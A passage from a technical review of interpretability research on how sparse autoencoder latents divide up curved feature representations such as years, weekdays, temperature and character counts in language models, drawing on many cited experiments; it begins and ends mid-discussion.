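The language-model test used the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of mixed text: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, 8 or 16 times the width of the residual stream. The sparsity settings were 64, 128 and 256 active latents, except in the L1 models, where the penalty weight controls sparsity. The 25 resulting autoencoders explained between 0.841 and 0.961 of the variance, and the main analysis used only the 16 that explained more than 0.85.

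They then collected activations at the last token of texts about nine concepts.

| Concept | Texts | Source | Shape, according to Bhalla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 | template | line |
| Age | 99 | template | line |
| Day of the week | 420 | template | circle |
| Year | 199 | template | helix |
| Colour | about 900 | template | paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Location | about 4,000 | template | branching tree |
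| Formality | 1,000 | existing dataset | line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | Wikipedia text | line |
| Political bias | varies | dataset expanded by GPT-5 | one-dimensional |

For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one at a time, as in the synthetic test, and recorded how much variance the group explained. If the autoencoders captured manifolds compactly, the explained variance would level off once the number of latents reached about the ambient dimension. Averaged over concepts and architectures, it levelled off only with many more latents. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds.

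Non-negative activations would only double the number of latents needed for compact capture, which is too few to explain this result. Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted groups as often having about ten times as many latents as the ambient dimension. Individual latents also seem to respond to only part of a manifold. In the temperature example from *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its own work, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the manifold and one for extreme heat fires at the other. Latents for years also respond to parts of the range, and their responses are smooth and overlapping.

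The researchers chose the nine concepts, several because earlier work had already found a shape in their representations, so the test doesn't show how common dilution is among everything that layer 19 represents. The average over concepts and architectures could also hide a manifold that one architecture captures well.

In a real model nobody knows a manifold's true contribution, so variation among the texts has to serve as a proxy. A template such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" helps because only the number changes. But it shows temperature in only one setting, so latents that respond to temperatures in recipes or fevers would not appear. The natural sentences, by contrast, differ in much besides length, and latents that respond to those other differences could enlarge the group.

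In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) examined 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models from Google. Widening the dictionary reduced the error faster in some layers than in others, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted this rate better than the layer's depth did. Results from layer 19 of one model may therefore not hold for other layers.

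Results from other models are consistent with this, though they come from different measurements. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents for their responses to the names of the months. The 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28 per cent of the set's activation on those names. The months are therefore spread over more latents than clean shattering would require, since that would need only one latent per month. Some of the 77 may respond to something else about the words, such as their role in a date, so the figure may overstate the fragmentation.

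Fel and colleagues show that in InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, each autoencoder latent for curved lines fires on a narrow range of orientations, and together the latents cover every orientation. The network's own neurons already divide up the orientations this way but leave gaps, so the autoencoder refined an existing division by mostly filling those gaps.

Concepts can also fragment without being tiled manifolds. Vision autoencoders often encode neighbouring patches of the same object with different latents, which leaves holes in the area where a latent should fire. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to a training loss that treats each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't favour latents that cover connected regions. Dilution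 in a language model could also have causes besides curvature, and the Llama test doesn't separate them.

### How the encoder shapes the pieces

The five architectures in the Llama test may break a manifold in different places. Hindupur and colleagues argue that a latent can respond to one concept alone only if the region where it fires can match the region the concept occupies. ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire in regions with flat boundaries and TopK latents in regions with angular ones, so choosing between them involves an assumption about how concepts lie in activation space.

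A manifold's shape affects which parts of it a single latent can pick out. A ReLU latent fires only on one side of a flat boundary. If temperatures lie on a straight line from cold to hot, a latent can fire on either end but not on mild temperatures alone. Bending the line makes this possible, because the middle then sticks out and a flat boundary can cut it off. On a helix, one flat boundary can cut off part of every turn, so a latent could fire at regular intervals. Some latents for years do fire every ten years.

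Under TopK, a latent can fire on just the middle of a straight line if it scores higher than the other latents there. For example, let the position $t$ run from $-1$ to $1$, and let three latents have scores of $-t$, $0.5$ and $t$. If only the highest-scoring latent fires, the first fires when $t$ is below $-0.5$, the second when $t$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and the third when $t$ is above $0.5$.

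Hindupur and colleagues tested the effect of flat boundaries using clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and some further out. They scored each latent with F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on every point of a cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one, because a boundary that included the inner cluster also included others. TopK latents did only moderately well on both. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a plain-language account, goes further and claims that a latent will never activate for a concept with the wrong geometry. The experiment supports the weaker claim that latents can fire on such a concept without being specific to it, as they did on the inner cluster.

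A second experiment shows a drawback of fixing $k$. It used five synthetic clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU adapted to the higher-dimensional clusters. In a language model, a single $k$ would likewise be too small for some combinations of manifolds and too large for others. Synthetic tests by Bhalla and colleagues link too large a $k$ to dilution.

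Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to avoid both limitations. Each latent has a reference point in activation space and responds according to how far the input is from that point, in competition with the other latents. The number of latents that fire can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster by tiling the data with local patches. Its designers count this tiling as a success because each patch belongs to a single concept, but they warn that a very sparse SpaDE can divide a concept too finely. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama, it explained only about 62 per cent of the variance, too little for their main analysis.

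## What do latents for numbers, years and dates respond to?

A tuning curve plots a latent's average activation against the value of some quantity, such as the year. Some latents for years have tuning curves with a bump every ten years. If each latent covered one stretch of a manifold, each curve would instead have a single bump, and together the bumps would form an overlapping row.

### Decades and last digits

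Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for the top ten latents of each of their Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries, using the last token of sentences that end with a year. In most autoencoders, some latents carried information about the decade and others responded to the last digit.

A latent for the last digit 7 fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 but not on most of the years between them, so its receptive field is in separate pieces. The code therefore has two scales, like decimal notation, with one group of latents giving a year's rough position and the other its position within the decade.

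Such a code needs far fewer latents than a row of one-year intervals. Write the year as $t = 10D + r$, where $D$ counts decades and $r$ is the last digit, and suppose the year's contribution to the activation is a sum of two vectors:

$$\phi(t) = a_D + b_r$$

An autoencoder can then reconstruct any year with two active latents, one for the decade and one for the last digit. Representing 200 years this way takes 30 latents, 20 for decades and 10 for digits, compared with 200 if each year has its own, but it requires one more active latent per input.

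A helix that makes one turn every ten years has this form, since the position around the turn depends only on $r$ and the distance along the axis is the sum of an amount for $D$ and an amount for $r$. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' description of the shape for years as a helix. But a perfect helix wouldn't need separate decade latents, because its decade part lies along a straight line, which one latent of varying strength could represent. A ReLU latent also couldn't isolate a decade in the middle of such a helix. Each full turn changes the latent's pre-activation by the same amount, so a latent that fires in 1987 but not in 1977 must also fire in 1997. If some decade latents peak in the middle of the range, either the curve also bends at the larger scale or competition between latents, as in TopK, narrows the range of years each one fires on.

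The tokeniser offers a more mundane explanation. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". A latent that fires every ten years may simply respond to the token "7", while "198" specifies the decade. Because the two scales of the code coincide with the two tokens, tuning curves alone can't show whether the latents represent time periodically or represent how the year is written. Testing them on a house number such as 4217, which also ends in a separate "7", would help to distinguish these possibilities.

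Periodic structure also appears in representations of ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that advances in one direction while circling in others. Their interventions indicate that the models use this helix to add and subtract. This evidence concerns the shape of the representation, not latents. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A review of that paper describes a latent that fires when the numbers to be added end in 6 and 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. It responds to the last digits, whatever the size of the numbers.

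### Which latents fire for 1987?

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for each decade and one for each last digit, with curves that overlap a little. The years in this table are invented to illustrate the two kinds of latent, but four latents of this sort might fire for 1987:

| Latent | Where it fires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 1976 to 1993, strongest in the middle | which year of the decade |
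| 1990s | 1986 to 2003, weak in 1987 | which year, and whether the 1990s have begun |
| Last digit 7 | 1967, 1977, 1987 and so on, weaker one year either side | which decade |
| Last digit 8 | 1968, 1978, 1988 and so on, weaker one year either side | which decade, and which side of the 8 |

The strongest decade latent and the strongest digit latent in the table together identify the year, which no single latent does. The weak latents help to fix the position between neighbouring peaks. Someone who looked only at the third latent would find texts about 1967, 1987 and 2007, and could reasonably label it "years ending in 7", "dates" or "the digit 7".

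An experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi roughly measures how well real latents distinguish the members of a family of words, such as the weekdays. They used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and dictionaries of 24,576 latents. For each of ten families, including weekdays, months and numbers, they chose up to six latents that best detected the family as a whole. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which member was present from those latents' activations. The best ordinary autoencoder reached an average accuracy of 68.9 per cent. Some of the errors arise because the selection favoured latents that respond to every weekday over those that distinguish Monday from Tuesday. Six latents are also few for a family of twelve months.

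### Circles found by clustering latents

Tuning curves require a researcher to choose the quantity in advance. Engels and colleagues started from the dictionary instead. They reasoned that latents covering one circle would have decoder directions close to those of their neighbours, so grouping latents by direction might bring the whole circle together. Their method has three steps:

1. Compare the decoder directions of all latents and group those that are similar.
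2. For each group, take the activations on which at least one of its latents fires, and reconstruct them with every other latent set to zero.
3. Plot the reconstructions along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and look for a shape.

They first applied this to layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using an existing dictionary of about 25,000 latents. They divided the latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of the groups by eye. Three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around what looked like a circle.

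For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents, which was too large for the same clustering algorithm. Instead, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each set of latents that remained connected as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups, and they inspected around 2,000 of them. They again found groups for days and months, and no other group they inspected was as clear.

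Inspecting some 2,500 groups turned up only five clear cases. Engels and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to find them, the researchers may not recognise what they see, or there may be few to find. They also scored the GPT-2 groups automatically, giving high scores to groups whose points could not be separated into two independent quantities and did not crowd around a single line. Days came 9th out of 1,000, years 15th and months 28th. These known circles ranked high, but several groups with no obvious interpretation ranked above them.

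In the Mistral plots of days and months, tokens for "weekend" fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, which sets the radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. This fits Olah's description of a manifold whose points sweep out rays from the origin.

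Each circle comes from a group of latents, so it doesn't show which part any one latent covers. Dalili and Mahdavi selected their 77 Mistral month latents from this same dictionary, which suggests that the circle of months involves dozens of latents.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral uses the circle they found from the latents. They gave it problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation to another day's position in the plane of the circle, and replaced everything outside the plane with an average. They measured the score of the original answer minus that of the answer for the new day, so a negative number means the intervention worked. At layer 8, the plane found from the latents gave $-2.01$ and a plane fitted directly to the problems gave $-2.58$. When they applied the same two planes at layer 6, the plane from the latents still gave $-2.32$, while the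 fitted one gave about 0.03. The plane from the latents therefore affects the answer, and it was less tied to one layer than the fitted plane.

A model can represent the days of the week in a circle and still do poorly at calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has such a circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, compared with 31 for Mistral.

### The shape of years, dates and colours

The year 1999 has no special connection to 1900, although Engels and colleagues call the representation of years circular. Modell and colleagues scaled the GPT-2 reconstructions to length one and plotted them in three dimensions, where the years formed an open curve. To check the order, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured its distance from 1900 along the links. The ranking by distance matched the true order of the years almost perfectly (Spearman correlation above 0.99, Kendall correlation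 0.97).

The curve comes only from tokens that stand for a whole year, so the split between "198" and "7" that complicates the Llama result can't have caused it. The test establishes order along the curve but provides little evidence about finer structure, such as a ten-year cycle. The points also come from an autoencoder's reconstructions, so they would omit any part of the representation that the chosen latents miss.

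Dates within a year form a loop, with 31 December next to 1 January. Modell and colleagues found this in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a whole text into one list of 3,072 numbers. In the same model, the names of colours roughly form a loop in the order of the colour wheel (red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange). Neither result involved an autoencoder, so the loops show which shapes a dictionary might have to cover, but not how its latents would divide them.

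### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent is strongest at each point in the space around Llama's representations of the days of the week. The latents' regions line up with individual days, so one latent dominates around Monday and another around Tuesday. Because the map shows only the strongest latent, the regions look more exclusive than they are if several latents fire at once. The map also includes points that real text may never produce, and the boundaries between days may run through such points.

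Later work suggests that they do. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each day of the week, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an activation along it in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output and its activity in later layers barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The stable areas also extended inwards and outwards from the curve, forming seven spokes.

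Positions between neighbouring days could represent time of day. Engels and colleagues found that, in layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama, but they were small. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

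They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. A step of the same size in a direction outside the curve changed it by one to two hours. That direction was taken from the difference between late and early times. Llama therefore represents the time of day almost entirely in directions outside the curve.

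The gaps were also empty for real text. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and made versions of each with the other six days. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, but after they subtracted each excerpt's average across its seven versions, which removes the influence of the preceding text, the points fell into seven separate clusters.

A latent that covers Tuesday and stops before Wednesday may therefore match a division in the model itself. The dictionary still loses the order of the days, because a single latent for Tuesday doesn't indicate that Wednesday comes next. Mistral's "weekend" tokens occupy a position between two days, but they could be an eighth state rather than evidence of a continuum. Gupta and colleagues also found that the scores for weekday names contribute substantially to the staircase but don't fully explain it. A week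 has only seven named days, so these results may not apply to quantities with many more values, such as temperature.

### A correct label for part of a scale

Bhalla and colleagues' temperature sentences are a cleaner test than the years because they all end in the same word, "outside". If a latent's activation at that word varies with the temperature, the variation must come from information earlier in the sentence.

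The two latents in Goodfire's example, labelled for cold weather and extreme heat, respond to opposite ends of this scale. A language model usually generates such labels by describing what the texts that activate a latent have in common. A common test of a label is whether it predicts which new texts will activate the latent. If the first latent fires on texts about frost and snow, "cold weather" is an accurate label and should pass this test.

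But neither label mentions the other latent or the temperatures in between. We also can't tell from the label "cold weather" whether the latent responds more strongly at 0 degrees than at 30, which a tuning curve would show. Llama seems to represent these temperatures on one scale. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the layer 19 activation from the cold end to the hot end, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This is only moderate evidence that the representation itself is continuous, because Gupta and colleagues showed at layer 28 that steering at a late layer can make even the days of the week look continuous.

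The usual test of labels doesn't expose this problem and may even favour fragments. Dalili and Mahdavi found that, in GPT-2, labels for ordinary latents scored between 86.3 and 88.4 per cent, while labels for groups of directions trained to act as single units scored 83.2 per cent. They suggest that a group covering several related values is harder to capture in one description. A high score shows that the label fits the latent, but the latent may cover only part of what the network represents. Someone searching a dictionary's labels for "temperature" could miss both of Llama's latents and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent temperature.

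## What do latents for token position and character count respond to?

Latents for character count respond to ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters since the last line break. Many latents for token position similarly respond to ranges of distance from the start of the text. Neither quantity is written in the text, so these latents can't simply be responding to particular tokens, as a latent for years ending in 7 might be. A short program can compute both quantities at every token, which makes the tuning curves easy to measure.

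### Ten latents for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. The text doesn't include the width, but by the third line Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability. The character count at each token includes the token's own characters.

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed latents for character count while studying a single passage. Its last word, "called", activated two of them, one that fires at counts of about 35 to 55 and another that fires at about 45 to 65. To find more, they measured how strongly each latent in a 10-million-latent crosscoder activated, on average, at each count. For ten latents, the average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each of these latents rises and falls in activation over its own range, and the ranges get wider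 as the count grows, so the latents separate small counts more finely than large ones. At most counts, two latents are active. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

This curve occupies about six dimensions, so a plus-and-minus basis would need twelve latents, with about six active at a time. Tiling uses ten here, with fewer active at once. Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, described groups in Llama with about ten times as many latents as the ambient dimension. The crosscoder's total of ten may be slightly low, because a search for smooth, strongly varying curves could miss latents that follow the count only in certain contexts.

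### Rebuilding the curve

To see how well the ten latents reproduce the curve of average activations, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the activations from those latents alone, averaged the results at each count and plotted them in the curve's six dimensions. The reconstruction follows the true curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions. It resembles a spline, which approximates a smooth curve by joining short, simple pieces. As the count rises, one latent's activation falls while the next one's grows, and the reconstruction moves from the first latent's decoder direction towards the second's.

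The count is less precise for single tokens. The researchers trained a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations after layer 1 to predict which of the 150 counts was correct. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 5 characters. Because the activations are already uncertain by several characters, a latent that covers 20 characters blurs the count less than its width suggests.

A linear regression at the same point predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A curve that advances steadily in one direction while bending in others would give the same result, so the fit doesn't show that Haiku stores the count along a straight line.

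Neighbouring latents among the ten have similar decoder directions, those further apart have partly opposite directions, and those even further apart have somewhat similar directions again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing for the ripples that follow a sharp peak.

Ringing comes from fitting many distinct values into few dimensions. Imagine points around a circle, each with a vector that should resemble its close neighbours' and be perpendicular to all the rest. An exact solution needs many dimensions. The best approximation in five keeps only a constant and the two slowest waves around the circle. If they all have equal weight, two points an angle $\theta$ apart have a similarity of

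$$s(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

The similarity falls from 1 at zero degrees to $-0.25$ at about 104 degrees, then climbs to 0.2 on the far side of the circle. A sum of so few waves can't stay flat at zero away from its peak. Gurnee and colleagues got the same ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the others. A positive similarity between two distant count latents is therefore a by-product of the curve and doesn't mean they respond to related counts.

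### Changing the count inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether Haiku uses this subspace. In the first, they set the subspace's contribution to zero at one early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The second experiment used the passage that ends in "called". Its lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", won't fit, so Haiku predicts a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activation $\mu_{42}$ for the true count and added the average $\mu_c$ for another count:

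$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers, and also adjusted the count on the word before "called" to keep the two counts consistent. Changing only the six dimensions still altered whether Haiku broke the line. Haiku compares the count with the line width to estimate how much room is left.

Because both experiments treat the subspace as a whole, they are good evidence that Haiku uses the count stored there, but not that it uses ten separate ranges. Any other set of latents spanning the same six dimensions would fit the results equally well.

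### Other counts in the same model

Gurnee and colleagues found similar families of latents for related quantities. Line-width latents fire on the line-break token and respond to the number of characters since the previous break. Another family responds to the number of characters remaining before the limit. That quantity covers a smaller range, and two dimensions capture 92 per cent of the variance in its representation. Other latents respond to how much room was left when a line ended. These help predict the next word, because a word that would have fitted in that space should already be on the previous line.

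The latents for token length are less orderly. At the first layer, different latents respond to short, medium and long tokens, with some overlap, but some common tokens activate none of these latents. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that latents specific to those common tokens also encode their length.

In Markdown tables, one family of latents responds to the row number and another to the column number. The researchers identified these families using only 20 synthetic tables. In larger tables, probes for the row and column also showed ringing.

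Reading the texts that activate a latent would probably not have revealed these families. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on synthetic text with known counts. The temperature labels have the same weakness, but it is more severe here because "fires near line breaks" doesn't indicate that a number is involved.

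### Earlier work on position

A network can also track a count without tiling it, using a single unit whose activity rises or falls steadily. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) describes such a unit in a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one character at a time. The unit's activity starts high on each line and decays with every character until the next line break.

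*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes sparse autoencoder latents that fire on a large share of tokens and track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The search for these latents used a rank correlation, which detects activations that steadily rise or fall with distance but can miss a latent whose activation peaks in the middle. The result therefore shows that latents with steadily changing activations exist, but not whether they are more common than latents that respond to a limited range of distances.

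A network's own neurons can also tile position. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the second layer of the smallest model, they found ten neurons that switch on and off at particular positions regardless of the text. The neurons share the same pattern, each shifted by a different amount, and together they cover all 2,048 positions with no neuron redundant. The larger models had no such oscillating neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports neurons with various positional patterns in GPT-2 medium, mostly in layers 0 to 2.

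GPT-2 is an unusually clean test for autoencoders because it adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. These position vectors form a helix (*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*). *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, a research note from 2024, examined an autoencoder trained on the sum of the two vectors in GPT-2 small, before the first layer. The autoencoder had 24,576 latents and was trained on texts 128 tokens long.

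About 50 latents responded to position, and almost none responded to both position and the token. The first few positions had their own latents, sometimes several each, while later positions shared latents that each covered a range. Before the ReLU, each latent's response was close to a sine wave, as expected from projecting a helix onto a line. The wave rose above zero only once within the 128 positions, so the ReLU left a single bump. On longer texts, the position latents fired again at positions far outside their original range. A latent's single receptive field can therefore depend on the range of values in its training data.

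The GPT-2 dictionary used about one latent for every 2.6 positions, and the Haiku crosscoder one for every 15 characters, even though the crosscoder had about 400 times as many latents in total. So dictionary width alone doesn't determine how finely latents tile a quantity. One likely reason is that GPT-2's position vectors are exact, whereas Haiku has to estimate the character count.

In image models, position is two-dimensional. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) studied four models that split a picture into a grid of patches, and found between 18 and 24 latents in each that together cover the grid. Some respond to the row and others to the column, so a few latents can specify many patches, much as decade and last-digit latents together specify a year. In one model, a probe identified the exact patch 99.7 per cent of the time. Setting the position latents to zero reduced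 this to 22.9 per cent, while removing a random set of latents reduced it only to 99.1 per cent.

### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku, so replications use models with public weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested five model families. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 per cent of the line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent despite being smaller than the largest GPT-2, so the ability depends on more than size.

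They then ranked the latents in existing dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 by how much their average activation varied with the character count. Many of the top latents had hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma that peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 covered almost the full range in all three models, though GPT-2's curves were less clean and clustered towards the ends of the line. These results from different models and dictionaries support the original finding of tiling.

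Sinii and Balagansky used only one line width. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, a latent that peaks at 62 characters could equally be responding to the 88 characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, so they could separate character count from characters remaining. Sinii and Balagansky's reconstruction test is also weaker. They projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected latents' directions, and this preserved the curve almost completely in Llama and Gemma. That shows the directions span the right space, but not that the latents fire with the right strengths to trace the curve.

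The replication's results differ from the original's on where the curve appears and how many dimensions it takes up. In Haiku, the character count is already easy to read after layer 1, and six dimensions hold 95 per cent of the variance. In the open models, the layer where a linear probe worked best was never one of the first two, and three dimensions usually held most of the variance.

| Model | Layer where the probe works best | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three dimensions |
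|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The late layer for Gemma 3 4B is probably not an artifact of the probe. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also found a smooth spiral in this model at layers 18 and 22, while in early layers the averages looked more like a line squashed at one end. But interventions on the count subspace had a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5, so the layer with the clearest curve isn't necessarily where the count affects the output most.

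There may be fewer dimensions because the count is coarser. In the simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, making each point attract more of its neighbours reduced the ripples, and a model that separates counts less sharply needs them less. The lower probe scores fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. The remaining dimensions could still be useful even though they explain little of the variance, since small ripples could help to separate neighbouring counts.

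Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added a causal test in Llama 3.1 8B. They too found that the character count was represented most clearly at layer 5, where three dimensions captured 96.8 per cent of the variance. Removing those dimensions sharply increased line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

They also fine-tuned the model to bring its count representation closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But copying only the improved helix into the original model lowered the error to 12.9, so most of the gain depended on changes outside the helix's three dimensions. The model's line breaking depends on the helix and also on other parts of the activation.

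In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. The count curve appeared at about the same time as accurate line breaking. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Character count might be an unusually tidy quantity, so Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves and latents for other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They studied bracket nesting depth, indentation in Python code, row and column in a table, and a number's power of ten. For the two Gemma models, they used public dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. Qwen3 4B had no public dictionary, so its results concern only the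 shape of the representations.

In each dictionary, they took the 20 latents whose average activation varied most with the quantity. They called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its tuning curve only rose or only fell, apart from small deviations. The table gives the results at the layer with the most selective latents.

| Quantity | Values | Selective, 2B / 9B | Monotonic, 2B / 9B |
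|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 15 / 9 | 4 / 5 |
| Indentation level | 0 to 5 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 8 / 10 | 2 / 1 |
| Magnitude | 0 to 8 | 12 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that latents tile bracket depth cleanly. For indentation and table rows, the latents mostly detect the first value, such as unindented code or the top row. For magnitude, the tuning curves are erratic and don't form an orderly family.

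The evidence that latents cover bracket depth with a full row of overlapping ranges is much weaker than the evidence for Haiku's character count. Some latents peak at depths other than 0, but the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 clearly differs. A latent that only detects the absence of nesting would therefore count as selective, and the single outlying value could also explain why one dimension holds over 90 per cent of the variance. A probe for depth scored at least 99 per cent on its training data but only 53 to 57 per cent on new data, which suggests that it had partly learned accidental links between particular tokens and depths.

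The selectivity test is also stricter for indentation than for bracket depth. A latent that responds equally to two of the six indentation levels fails, while one that responds equally to three of the eleven bracket depths passes. This may explain part of the gap between brackets and indentation.

Magnitude has a different problem because each value covers a wide range, such as every number from 100 to 999. If a model represents numbers partly by repeating patterns in their digits, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix suggests, averaging over that range would blur those patterns. The erratic curves are evidence against an orderly set of latents for powers of ten, but the same dictionaries could still tile the numbers themselves.

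Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a model can read the quantity from the token itself, and more complicated shapes when it has to combine information from several positions. Character count doesn't fit this rule well. Haiku has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break, yet its ten latents form the most orderly tiling found so far for a count in a language model. Neither does bracket depth, since the same bracket can occur at any depth. How much training a model gets on the task may matter more. Wrapped text is common in training data, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the representations are so crisp because Haiku does the task so well.

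## How do several overlapping latents encode one value?

Overlapping latents encode a value through their relative activations. In Haiku, a latent that fires from about 35 to 55 characters can't specify the count alone, because two counts, one on each side of its peak, activate it equally. A neighbour that fires on only one side of that peak shows which count is right, and the relative strength of the two activations gives a more precise count than either latent's range. Neuroscientists call this a population code. Bhalla and colleagues interpret Llama's latents for years the same way, with the year encoded by the latents' joint activity rather than by any single latent.

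### Population codes in the brain

Tuning curves come from recordings of single neurons. Hubel and Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to a bar at one orientation and more weakly as the bar turns away from it. The place cells that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported in 1971 respond similarly to an animal's location.

In 1986, Georgopoulos and colleagues showed how to read the direction of a monkey's reach from many neurons in its motor cortex. Each neuron they recorded was most active for reaches in one preferred direction but also responded to a wide range of others. They drew an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, scaled it by the neuron's activity and added up the arrows. The sum pointed close to the direction of the reach. A sparse autoencoder's decoder similarly scales each latent's decoder vector by the latent's activation and adds up the results.

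Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called the use of broad, overlapping receptive fields coarse coding. Suppose two latents could only be on or off, with receptive fields of 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. Together they would separate three ranges. Only the first latent would be on from 35 to 45, both from 45 to 55, and only the second from 55 to 65. Each of these ranges is half as wide as either latent's receptive field.

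The precision of such a code depends on how often a changing value crosses the edge of a field. With $n$ fields of radius $r$ spread through a space of $k$ dimensions, the number of edges that a straight path crosses is proportional to

$$n\, r^{\,k-1}$$

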